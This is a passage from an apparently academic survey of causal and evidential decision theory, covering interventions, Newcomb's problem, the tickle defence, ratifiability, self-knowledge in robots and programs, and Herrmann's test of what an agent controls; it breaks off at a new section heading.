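If the disposition determines the choice, the choice has no error term, so nothing can vary it independently of the disposition. Schwarz thinks the agent still faces a real decision. Few people believe that robots have free will that escapes causation, yet robots have to decide what to do, and many people study decision theory in order to program them. Pearl's method of replacing an equation would still give a probability of 0.5 that the box is full. But we would be evaluating a hypothetical change that nothing in the situation could produce, whereas Glymour and Meek proposed conditioning on an action.

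Even when the choice has an independent source of variation, it may be the wrong kind. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box or both, whatever its disposition. These fluctuations can meet all of Woodward's conditions, but the agent does not control them, and they do not depend on its beliefs or desires. If we evaluate one-boxing by conditioning on such a fluctuation, we learn how good it would be for a muscle twitch to make the agent take one box, which does not help the agent decide.

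An agent could make its act independent of the states by tossing a coin and acting on the result. The agent would then choose only whether to toss the coin, and that choice may have causes that the predictor knows about. So an event can be independent of the states without being under the agent's control, or the reverse. Glymour and Meek's proposal needs an event that is both.

### Evidence about later effects

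Even if a suitable intervention variable exists, the derivation above assumes that the agent has no evidence about the effects of its choice. An example from Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* shows why this matters. Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers, so contamination at one is no evidence about contamination at the other. The next day she has food poisoning. If she now learns that the lunch was fine, she should become more suspicious of the dinner. Her illness is a collider, a variable that two arrows on a path point into. Two causes of a collider may be independent until we learn the value of the collider or one of its effects, and dependent afterwards.

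The same thing can happen to a choice. In Stern's birthweight problem, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking or a genetic condition could cause the low weight, and the condition is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she smoke, since that would be a less worrying explanation?

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let 10 per cent of babies have the genetic condition, and let all of these be underweight. Of the other babies, 30 per cent are underweight if the mother smokes and 5 per cent if she does not. Before she hears from the oracle, the probability of the condition is 0.1 whether she intervenes to smoke or to abstain. Afterwards,

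P(condition | underweight, smokes) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27

P(condition | underweight, abstains) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If half of the babies with the condition survive, and 95 per cent of the other underweight babies do, the chance of survival is about 83 per cent given that she intervenes to smoke and 64 per cent given that she intervenes to abstain. Smoking therefore ranks higher under Jeffrey's formula, even when we apply the formula to interventions. But smoking cannot change the baby's genes, so a causal decision theorist would advise her to abstain.

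Evidence about a collider does not always make independence fail. Stern also describes Muggsy, who lives on a planet where two genes cause shortness. One of them also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short. If he abstains from smoking, he probably lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that he is short because of the cancer gene. Abstaining is therefore bad news, and EDT can advise him to smoke even though he dislikes it. But an intervention to smoke or abstain gives him no evidence about either gene, because his height is not an effect of his choice. Independence fails only when the agent has evidence about an effect of the intervention, as the pregnant woman does.

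Stern calls choices made with such evidence exotic. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, had already extended Glymour and Meek's approach to exotic cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. Stern proposes changing how the agent learns from the evidence. The woman should update as though something outside the model had made her baby underweight. This cuts the arrows into the baby's weight, and the probability of the genetic condition returns to 0.1 whichever option she considers.

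The remedy gives the advice that causal decision theorists want, but it has her ignore a possibility she should take seriously, that the oracle's report is true because she is about to smoke. Stern agrees that she has reason to believe this might be so, but replies that if it is, she has no genuine choice to make. Gallow has applied the remedy to agents who are certain that their evidence results from the choice they are now making. Stern answers that practical rationality offers such agents no guidance and that it does not matter what they do.

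### When the chances are uncertain

A more ordinary kind of ignorance, not knowing which expert to trust, also undermines the argument. Stern describes two meteorologists who forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day. One gives each event a chance of 0.8 and the other 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. Someone who thinks each meteorologist is equally likely to be right has a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If they learn that it rained in New Orleans, the first meteorologist becomes twice as likely to be right as the second, and their credence in bad air rises to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. The rain has no causal connection with the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which meteorologist is right.

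Schwarz constructs a case with the same structure for an agent's own choice. A hidden factor C influences both whether the agent smokes (A) and an outcome O that the agent wants. Smoking has no effect on O. An intervention variable I can make the agent smoke, whatever the value of C. The agent is certain that this graph is correct, but has equal credence in two hypotheses about the chances. I = 1 and O = 1 each have a chance of 0.9 according to H1 and 0.1 according to H2. Under both hypotheses, I and O are independent.

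Schwarz assumes that the agent matches its credences to the chances whenever it knows them. Its initial credence in the outcome is then

P(O = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and its credence in the intervention is also 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the intervention supports the first hypothesis:

P(H1 | I = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

Averaging over the two hypotheses with these new credences gives

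P(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same calculation gives 0.18 conditional on I = 1 not occurring. An agent that values the outcome at 100 would therefore value intervening to smoke at 82 and not doing so at 18, even though the agent is certain that smoking does not affect the outcome. Schwarz concludes that conditioning on interventions does not turn EDT into a causal theory.

The chance hypothesis here plays the same part as the disposition in Newcomb's problem. The agent's act is evidence about the hypothesis but does not influence it, and the hypothesis matters to the outcome. Cutting arrows cannot remove the evidential link between act and hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns the probabilities attached to the graph and is not a variable in it.

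Stern answers the suspicion that the graph omits a common cause by pointing out that both meteorologists treat the events as independent, which events with a common cause normally are not. The example also works with a European victory in the next World Cup in place of the air in Shanghai. Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu respond differently, by letting the agent keep a set of probability functions without averaging them. Each function then satisfies the Causal Markov Condition even though their average does not. Stern thinks this may be reasonable for an agent that has no opinion about which function is correct. But an agent with definite credences in the hypotheses may surely average, just as someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed may have a credence of 0.75 in heads.

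### Averaging over causal hypotheses

In a paper of 2017, Stern dealt with uncertain chances by returning to the structure of Lewis's theory. Each dependency hypothesis K is now a causal model, complete with its probabilities. The agent works out the value of an intervention within each model and averages the results:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · Σ P(o | do(a), K) · u(o)

The weights P(K) are the agent's credences before it considers the act. In Schwarz's example, both options now give the desired outcome a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the agent no longer sees a reason to smoke.

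This repair works, but as Stern acknowledges, it gives up the idea that both sides use Jeffrey's formula. Jeffrey would weight each hypothesis K by P(K|a), whereas Stern weights it by P(K). Stern's formula therefore leaves out the evidence that the act provides about K, and the graph does not explain why the agent should ignore that evidence. Huber adds that the theory's recommendations can depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, a problem that Jeffrey's theory does not have. Huber argues that treating the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities can avoid this problem.

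Schwarz argues that once we average over hypotheses, we no longer need interventions. Newcomb's problem can be represented by two causal models with the same graph but different probabilities. In the first, the predictor is certain to have forecast one-boxing, and in the second, two-boxing. The opaque box is therefore full in the first model and empty in the second, whether we condition on the act or intervene on it. Averaging with fixed weights then favours taking both boxes by 1,000 dollars. This method doesn't require an independent cause of the choice, so it avoids the difficulties about determined choices and muscle twitches. Schwarz points out that this is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as dependency hypotheses.

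How much an agent needs interventions depends on how much each of her hypotheses settles. Suppose the patient deciding whether to take the drug uses a single causal model in which her illness has a 0.5 chance of being severe. Conditioning on taking the drug gives her a 0.58 probability of recovery, and she needs do(drug) to get the correct figure of 0.7. If she instead has one hypothesis on which the illness is severe and another on which it is mild, conditioning within each and averaging also gives 0.7, so interventions add nothing. Schwarz defends the finer division by arguing that what is already in the box is no longer a matter of chance when the agent decides. The same is true of the patient's illness. But an agent whose model comes from population statistics may not have separated these possibilities, and would still need to distinguish conditioning from intervening.

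The hypotheses can also fix too much. If they describe the past completely and the past determines the choice, each hypothesis allows only one act, and conditioning on any other is undefined. The hypotheses can replace interventions only if they fix everything that confounds the act and the outcome, but not the act itself.

### Constraining the chances of choices

Stern now favours a different repair, which would keep Jeffrey's formula. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* motivates it with the truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off. Causal decision theorists seem to violate this truism when they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To reconcile causal decision theory with the truism, Stern adds a condition on which choices count as genuine.

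Under the weaker condition, Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option. The chance can be any number, but it must be the same under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously. Stern suggests this might be plausible if agents know their own intentions without observing themselves.

The proof that the condition works is short. Let X be an option and Y a state, and suppose that they are independent under each hypothesis and that every hypothesis gives X the same chance c. If αᵢ is the agent's credence in hypothesis i, then

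P(X|Y) = Σ αᵢ · c · Pᵢ(Y) / Σ αᵢ · Pᵢ(Y) = c

The agent's credence in X is also c, so X and Y are independent in its credences too. In Schwarz's example, this would mean giving the intervention the same chance, say 0.5, under H1 and H2. The intervention would then support neither hypothesis, and the credence in the outcome would stay at 0.5. The assumption that the agent did not know how likely it was to intervene raised the credence to 0.82.

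Transparency doesn't help with the birthweight problem, because the woman may know all the chances. Stern therefore considers a stronger condition, Chance Indifference, which says that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. With the invented numbers above, if the initial chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.5, it rises to 0.37/(0.37 + 0.145), or about 0.72, given that the baby is underweight. Evidence about the baby's weight would therefore stop her choice from being genuine. Stern uses this to justify the earlier remedy of updating as though something outside the model had fixed the weight, since that keeps the chances of her options equal.

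Chance Indifference expresses the idea that nothing outside an agent should incline it towards any option. But upbringing, character and habit often incline people towards some options, and Stern admits that the condition may be too strict. It would mean that an honest person who was always likely to refuse a small bribe makes no genuine choice in refusing it, and that a machine following a deterministic program never makes a genuine choice at all. Stern is happy for critics to reject the conditions, and suggests that this would give them the start of a new argument against CDT. Someone who treats choices as interventions without accepting these conditions cannot always derive causal recommendations from Jeffrey's formula.

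### Agents that may not be intervening

Glymour and Meek say that an agent that thinks of itself as intervening will follow CDT's advice and one that doesn't will follow EDT's, but they take no stand on whether agents should think of themselves this way. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, finds this division too simple because agents can fail to intervene in different ways and can reasonably have an intermediate degree of confidence that they are intervening.

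A simple way to handle partial confidence would be to let r be the agent's credence that it is intervening and to average the two theories' values:

Value(one box) = r × 500,000 + (1 − r) × 900,000

Value(both) = r × 501,000 + (1 − r) × 101,000

Taking one box has the higher average unless r is greater than 0.99875, so an agent with even slight doubt about whether it is intervening would take one box. But this average uses the same r for both acts, although taking one box might be evidence that the agent is or is not intervening. Letting r depend on the act gives EDT's calculation again, as with the figure of 0.892 above. Stern argues that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails, and instead generalises the 2017 theory, which averages over causal models.

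Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also combines EDT and CDT, but with weights that depend on whether the agent thinks its act is determined. The motivation is a type of bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or keep it down, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | Past and laws require the arm to stay down | They do not |
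|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep it down | 1 | −10 |

The agent cannot influence the past or the laws, and raising the arm pays 9 dollars more in each column. The usual versions of CDT therefore recommend raising it. But if the agent raises its arm, the past and laws cannot have required the arm to stay down, so the agent is sure to lose 1 dollar. If the agent keeps its arm down, it is sure to win 1 dollar. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down.

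Kment's diagnosis is that CDT considers impossible combinations. When agents evaluate an act, they should hold fixed everything that they know their decision does not affect, including the connection between the past, the laws and the act. They should also assume that the act is compatible with the unaffected facts. Let D be the hypothesis that those facts determine whether the agent does a, and let ◇a say that they leave a possible. In the cases Kment considers, where an act and the unaffected facts together settle the outcome, the value of an act is

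P(D|◇a) · V(a|D) + P(not D|◇a) · U(a|not D)

where V is the value according to EDT and U the value according to CDT. An agent that is certain of D follows EDT, and one that is certain D is false follows CDT.

For Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that its choice is determined and thinks that, if so, either choice is equally likely. When it evaluates taking one box, it discards the possibilities in which the past rules this out. That leaves determined possibilities with a probability of 0.25 and undetermined ones with 0.5, so the weight on EDT is 1/3. Using the familiar values from the two theories,

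Value(one box) = 1/3 × 900,000 + 2/3 × 500,000 ≈ 633,333

Value(both) = 1/3 × 101,000 + 2/3 × 501,000 ≈ 367,667

With these payoffs, the agent should take one box whenever the weight on EDT is more than 1/800. Kment accepts that this violates the usual dominance principle, and proposes to restrict the principle.

Kment's theory does not require choices to be interventions, and it has definite implications for what an agent whose choices are determined should do. But whether an act is determined is a separate question from whether it is independent of the states. In one of Schwarz's two versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent departs from its disposition by chance one time in ten. In the other, the disposition determines the choice, and the predictor misreads the disposition one time in ten. If the chance in the first version is genuine, Kment's theory implies that the agent should take both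 boxes in the first version and one box in the second, although the choice is equally good evidence about the boxes' contents in both. An agent that knows only how often the predictor has been right cannot tell which version it is in.

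## When self-knowledge removes the correlation between act and state

An agent may learn nothing new about the causes of her act by performing it. For example, a patient who already knows how ill she is learns nothing about her illness from the fact that she takes a drug. In the 1980s, the philosophers Ellery Eells and Huw Price used this idea to defend EDT. They argued that when an act is only a symptom of something bad, a rational agent knows enough about her own mind that she would choose the same act under EDT as under CDT. If they are right, she can regard the states as evidentially independent of her act without claiming that the act is an intervention.

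### The tickle defence

Suppose that a gene causes lung cancer and also causes a craving for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. Half of the population has the gene. The craving affects 90 per cent of people with the gene and 10 per cent of people without it. With or without the gene, people smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the craving and 0.2 if they don't. Then

P(smokes | gene) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

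P(smokes | no gene) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Since the gene has a prior probability of 0.5, its probability is 0.74 given that someone smokes and 0.26 given that they abstain. Let smoking be worth 10 and having the gene −100. Under EDT, smoking has an expected value of 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining has an expected value of −26, so the agent should abstain, even though abstaining has no effect on whether the agent has the gene.

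Now suppose the agent notices that she has the craving. By Bayes' theorem,

P(gene | smokes, craving) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.9

The factor 0.8 cancels. If she abstains, the factor is 0.2, which also cancels, so the gene has probability 0.9 either way. Smoking is now worth −80 and abstaining −90, so smoking is the better choice under EDT, as it is under CDT. If she notices that she has no craving, the gene has probability 0.1 whatever she does, and smoking is again better by 10.

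Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the inner sensation that gives the cause away. Writing d for what the agent knows about her own beliefs and desires, it requires that, for every state s and act a,

P(s|a,d) = P(s|d)

In that case d "screens off" the state from the act, so the two are evidentially independent, in the same sense as before, for an agent who has already learned d.

An evidential agent has no incentive to acquire this knowledge. If she checks for the craving, she will smoke whether or not she has it, so she expects −40 from checking, compared with −26 from abstaining without checking. The defence therefore has to assume that a rational agent already has self-knowledge.

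Few choices come with a distinctive sensation, but Eells thought a rational agent never needs one to remove the correlation between act and state. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she believes this and knows her beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence about whether the common cause is present. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle".

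### When the cause affects follow-through

The gene might also affect whether people act on the craving. Let people with the craving smoke with probability 0.9 if they have the gene and 0.5 if they don't. For someone who knows she has the craving,

P(gene | smokes, craving) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94

P(gene | abstains, craving) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

The probabilities of acting on the craving no longer cancel, because they depend on the gene. Smoking is now worth about −84 and abstaining −64, so under EDT she should abstain even though she knows about the craving.

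The same test applies to Newcomb's predictor. Suppose an agent notices that it is inclined to take one box. If the predictor based its prediction only on that inclination and read it perfectly, the opaque box is certainly full, and the agent should take both boxes. But Stern points out that a predictor might also foresee whether the agent will follow its inclination. If such a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whatever the agent's inclination, the probability that the opaque box is full is still 0.9 given that the agent takes one box and 0.1 given that it takes both, so under EDT the agent should take one box.

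Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines Newcomb's problem so that nothing the participant knows, including how their deliberation is going, changes the probability that the prediction is correct given the act. So the tickle defence cannot solve the problem as Neal defines it, though it may show that a particular real case is not a Newcomb problem.

Bas van Fraassen devised a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the slips between decision and act are correlated. Suppose a prisoner is sure that her twin has made the same decision as she has. Each may slip and do the opposite. If she slips, her twin slips too with probability 0.9, and if she doesn't, the twin slips with probability 0.01. With the sentences used earlier, if she has decided to confess, her expected sentences are

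Confesses as decided: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95 years

Stays silent by a slip: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 years

She knows her beliefs, her desires and even her decision, yet staying silent is still good news about her twin.

In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Elliott Sober answer such cases by defending EDT without Eells's earlier assumption that the act and the outcome are independent given their common cause. They instead require the agent to believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. They argue that an agent who thinks her act will match the state however she deliberates should not think that standards of rational choice apply to her situation.

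In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) replies that this describes only the extreme case. Slips can depend on the state without making the act inevitable, and then deliberation still matters. In the gene example, a person with the craving can still smoke or abstain. Eells and Sober allow that standards of rational choice may apply to varying degrees, but Armendt notes that EDT would still give bad advice where those standards apply to a considerable degree.

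### Abstaining to avoid bad news

Price's argument relies on the agent's motive. In his example, which Dohrn discusses in *Egan and Agents*, Coco loves chocolate and learns that people often eat it because of a condition that precedes migraines. Chocolate doesn't cause migraines. Most people who abstain have no appetite for chocolate, but Coco would abstain only to avoid bad news. The general statistics may not hold for people with that motive, and Coco should use all the available evidence, including the motive. Price concludes that Coco has no usable probability for the condition given abstaining, and should therefore ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

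Dohrn objects that this reasoning would also justify a disastrous choice. In a case by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he should not press it. If Paul ignored the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, he would have as much reason to press the button as Coco has to eat the chocolate.

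On Dohrn's account, the motive makes only one of the two probabilities unavailable. Paul cannot say how likely he is to be a psychopath if he refrains to avoid the news, but pressing would still be strong evidence that he is one. He does not need the missing probability because nobody dies if he refrains, whereas Coco needs both probabilities to compare the options. Price's argument therefore gives Coco a reason to distrust the statistics without establishing that P(s|a,d) equals P(s|d).

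### Learning about oneself by deliberating

Eells did not settle whether the beliefs and desires in question are those an agent starts with or those she ends with. Jeffrey held that the final ones count. Skyrms tested this idea with a model of deliberation. Let x be an agent's credence that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and let x rise whenever taking both has the higher evidential value and fall whenever taking one does. Let g be the gap between the probability of a full box given one box and given both. Then

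V(one box) − V(both) = 1,000,000 × g − 1,000

so taking both looks better only when g is below 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

For example, let g = 3.2 · x · (1 − x), which gives a gap of 0.8 when she is undecided. As she leans towards one box, x falls and so does g. When x reaches about 0.0003, g is 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If x fell any further, taking both would look better and x would rise again, so she stays at that point, almost sure she will take one box. She ends up certain of taking both only if she starts with x above about 0.9997.

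Huttegger thinks Skyrms should not have tied self-knowledge to certainty about the act. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation as the agent learns about her inclinations, even when the acts have equal value. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but once the gap between the probabilities falls below 0.001, she starts to lean towards taking both, and she ends up certain that she will.

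This result assumes that reflection closes the gap. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for example if the agent believes that hidden factors influence her choice, or that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He says that an agent acts with "integrity" if nothing except her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she endorses determines her choice. EDT and CDT agree for agents who expect to act with integrity.

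Lewis had already granted that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem if rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents as well. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and ask separately who can use them. This approach is reasonable in a dispute about ideal rationality, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act before it knows itself well enough.

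### Ratifiability

Jeffrey also proposed distinguishing the decision from the act. A decision is ratifiable if, given that the agent has made it, no other act looks better than the one she decided on. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that having decided on one box makes the probability of a full box 0.9, and having decided on both makes it 0.1. The values of the acts are then

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
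|---|---|---|
| After deciding on one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| After deciding on both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Only the decision to take both is ratifiable. An evidential agent who restricts herself to ratifiable decisions will therefore follow CDT's advice here.

The upper right-hand value uses the probability of a full box given that the agent decided on one box but took both. The table assumes that this probability is still 0.9, so the act provides no evidence about the box beyond what the decision provides. This is the screening-off condition with the decision as d, and it fails for van Fraassen's prisoners. A prisoner who has decided to confess would rather find herself staying silent. One who has decided to stay silent expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07 years if she does so and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years if she slips and confesses. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable decision,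 but CDT recommends confessing.

Some problems have no ratifiable decision. For the traveller trying to avoid Death, deciding on either city makes the other look safer, and only a credence of 0.5 in going to each is stable.

Armendt also denies that ratifiability is a good test when a ratifiable decision exists. In a problem by Eells and William Harper, an accurate predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C:

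| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable, because if the agent decides on A, the forecast was probably "not C" and B looks better, and if she decides on C, A looks better. Eells and Harper conclude that B is correct. But an agent who begins with a credence of 0.8 in the forecast "C" expects 4.2 from A and only 2.2 from B, and Armendt thinks she should choose A. She should use anything she learns from deliberating, which is consistent with CDT. This seems right but incomplete, because an agent who knows the predictor's record can foresee that deciding on A will undermine her reason for choosing it.

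### Robots that don't know what they want

The figures for the gene describe a population in which people smoke for many reasons. Demski (2017) argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that these figures could not hold for a population of evidential agents. Such agents would abstain whether or not they had the gene, so the gene could not make them more likely to smoke.

To find a case that EDT agents could actually face, Demski imagines robots of two kinds, built in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and all the robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate the value of its acts, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no direct access to them, so a robot can learn which kind it is only from what it does.

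Suppose every robot smokes at random on rare occasions. If both kinds smoked equally often, smoking would reveal nothing and the smoke-lovers would all want to smoke, but if only smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a sign of certain death. In equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, though still very rarely. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and one that abstains is a smoke-lover with probability of about 0.5. A smoke-lover using EDT is indifferent, because it values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at −50. Smoke-lovers using CDT would all smoke, but nearly all of those using EDT miss out on smoking, although abstaining doesn't save them.

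Demski calls this a bad design for an agent, but not an unrealistic one. Johannes Treutlein replied with a case in which the same ignorance leads an agent using CDT to choose wrongly. Smoke-lovers now value smoking at 10 if the hunter will kill them and −90 if not, the other robots value it at −100, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A smoke-lover that uses CDT and thinks it is equally likely to be either kind of robot values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. But only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so a smoke-lover using EDT infers from choosing to smoke that the hunter will kill it. It therefore values smoking at 10 and smokes.

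Treutlein attributed the trouble to an inconsistency in the calculation, in which the robot considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover but values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. Another commenter defended CDT, arguing that the robot can infer its kind only from the result of its own calculation, which it cannot observe under the terms of the problem. Demski concluded from Treutlein's case that EDT agents mistake evidence for influence and CDT agents ignore evidence they could use.

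Demski later gave conditions under which self-knowledge makes the two theories agree. Let D be the probabilities with which the agent will choose each act. The agent must know D when it evaluates its acts, every act must keep at least a small probability, and nothing except D may influence which act occurs. Then P(s|a,D) = P(s|D), and both theories assign each act the same value. An evidential agent that meets these conditions takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it confesses in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself that uses different random numbers. The third condition rules out a gene that affects whether the agent follows through and a predictor that foresees the random numbers. Demski found this assumption the hardest to accept.

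### The agent's decision theory as a variable

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds the agent's reasoning to the causal graph as two variables, one for the decision theory the agent follows and one for its subjective model of the world. If the agent follows EDT or CDT, these variables completely determine its act. In Sjölander's version of the smoking problem, the gene affects neither variable, so it can influence smoking only among people who follow some other rule. The correlation between the gene and smoking must therefore come from those people.

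An evidential agent can use this to avoid the bad advice. Sjölander defines an EDT agent as one that conditions on its act alone, using statistics for the whole population. If the agent also conditioned on its own model and on the fact that it follows EDT, it would know that the gene had no part in its decision. Any small random slip would then be no evidence about the gene, provided the gene did not cause the slip. This would also hold if the gene affected the agent's model, as long as the agent knew what its model was.

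Sjölander compares the theories by asking how people would fare if a policymaker made everyone follow one of them. If the models that people use are correct and the choice of theory affects utility only through the act, CDT does at least as well as any theory that recommends the same act to everyone. In Newcomb's problem the second condition can fail, because a predictor may detect which theory someone follows. Suppose that people are more likely to be predicted to take both boxes under CDT than under EDT, by an amount Δ. If CDT leads everyone to take both boxes and EDT leads everyone to take one, CDT earns more on average only if

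Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

This ranks policies for a population, so a committed two-boxer can accept the ranking and still take both boxes.

### What a program could learn from its own code

A program that can read its own code can observe causes of its acts that people cannot observe in themselves. If its code, inputs and random numbers determine its output, then knowing all of them would screen off everything that influences the output through them. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in its memory would be an exception.

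However, knowing the code is different from knowing what it will output. Suppose a predictor has run an exact copy of the program on the same inputs and filled the opaque box accordingly. Before the program has finished deciding, its credences should be

P(full | one box, code) = 1

P(full | both boxes, code) = 0

The program's act is still evidence about the box, because the act would reveal what the code computes. To remove this correlation, the program would need to know the result of the computation it is carrying out.

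The program cannot always learn its own output in advance. If its procedure begins by running a complete copy of itself, the copy begins in the same way, and the program never reaches a decision. It might predict its output with less computation, from past behaviour or from a proof about its code. But if it becomes certain that it will take both boxes, P(one box) is zero and P(full | one box) is undefined, so EDT cannot compare taking both boxes with taking one. Sjölander notices a "touch of circularity" here, since an accurate probability given an act seems to presuppose that agents have already acted. He answers that the model exists first and causes the act, and the facts may later match it. That explains how the agent can act on a model, but not how it could know beforehand which act the model will produce.

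Demski's conditions avoid the difficulty by leaving the last step of the decision to chance. The program can know that it will take both boxes with probability 0.99, say, without knowing which act will follow. This helps only if the predictor doesn't have the random numbers. Programs usually generate these numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule, so a predictor that has copied both can compute them in advance.

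Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would also require a simulation so accurate that the person could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. A simulated participant who takes only the opaque box causes that box to be full. Suppose a participant assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possibility and wants the original to receive as much money as possible. On average, taking one box then gains 500,000 dollars through the prediction and loses 500 dollars by leaving the transparent box behind. CDT then also recommends taking one box, because the participant can no longer be sure that the contents are causally independent of the choice.

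## How an agent can tell what it controls

So far we have stipulated which acts are available. The driver can pay or refuse, and the agent in Newcomb's problem can take one box or both. An agent that models itself as part of the world is not given such a list. Its model includes the weather, the contents of boxes and its own movements, and it has to work out which of these it can control by choosing.

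Neither Savage's nor Jeffrey's decision theory explains how an agent can tell what it controls. Savage's agent picks the best available act, but the theory does not represent how the agent comes to believe that an act is available. Jeffrey counts a proposition as an act if the agent can make it true at will. But his formula also assigns a value to "it will be sunny tomorrow", and nothing in the agent's credences or utilities shows why the agent can't make that true. Herrmann tries to fill this gap with a test that uses only those credences and utilities. It tests what the agent believes it controls, and the agent may be wrong.

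### Credences that follow desirability

Someone who learns that friends are planning a picnic will want sunshine more, but will not expect it more. The same person may well become more confident of making sandwiches. Herrmann treats this difference as the mark of control, so that an agent regards a set of alternatives as under its control if its credences in them follow their desirability as it learns.

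His example is Hyperion, the sun god in an unfinished poem by Keats, who is deciding whether to fight Apollo. Apollo's sister Artemis may join in. Hyperion can ask the prophetess Phoebe whether Artemis will come, and Phoebe will either answer truthfully or ignore him. Here are some invented utilities:

| | Artemis joins | Apollo is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −10 | 10 |
| Stand aside | 0 | 0 |

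Suppose Hyperion has a credence of 0.4 that Artemis will join and 0.5 that Phoebe will answer, whatever the answer would be. He will stand aside if he hears that Artemis is coming and fight if he hears that Apollo is alone. If Phoebe doesn't answer, fighting has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10 = 2, so he will also fight in that case.

To state the test exactly, we need to distinguish a fact E from L(E), the event that the agent learns E and nothing more before it acts. Artemis may join without Hyperion learning that she will. Let ⊤ be the trivial proposition, which is true whatever happens, so that L(⊤) means learning nothing. Let U(A|E) be the expected utility given that A and E are both true. A set of alternatives, exactly one of which will come about, satisfies strong desirability tracking if for each alternative A there is a possible learning event L(E), perhaps with E =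 ⊤, such that

1. U(A|E) > U(B|E) for every other alternative B, and
2. P(A|L(E)) = 1.

There must also be no possible learning event for which some alternative meets condition 1 but not condition 2.

For standing aside, E is the proposition that Artemis will join. Given E, standing aside is worth 0 and fighting is worth −10. Hyperion is certain to stand aside if he learns E.

For fighting, the obvious choice of E is that Apollo is alone, but this does not work. Hyperion fights whenever Apollo is alone, whether Phoebe tells him so or ignores him. He therefore gives no credence to standing aside against Apollo alone, and the utility of doing so is undefined. Fighting is his default act, the one he will do if he learns nothing, so the evidence that goes with it is ⊤. He stands aside with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and fights with probability 0.8. If he fights, the probability that Artemis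 has joined is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so

U(fight|⊤) = 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 10 = 5

U(stand aside|⊤) = 0

Since he is certain to fight if he learns nothing, fighting passes as well.

An agent can pass this test only while it is unsure what it will do. If no possible news could change Hyperion's mind, he would already be certain of fighting, and Herrmann would say that Hyperion had no decision left to make. Like Joyce, Herrmann therefore lets an agent have credences in its acts while it deliberates. The strict inequality in condition 1 excludes ties. If two alternatives are equally good, deliberation does not affect which one comes about, so Herrmann treats whatever breaks the tie as part of the world outside the agent's control.

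### Trying, and control without a description

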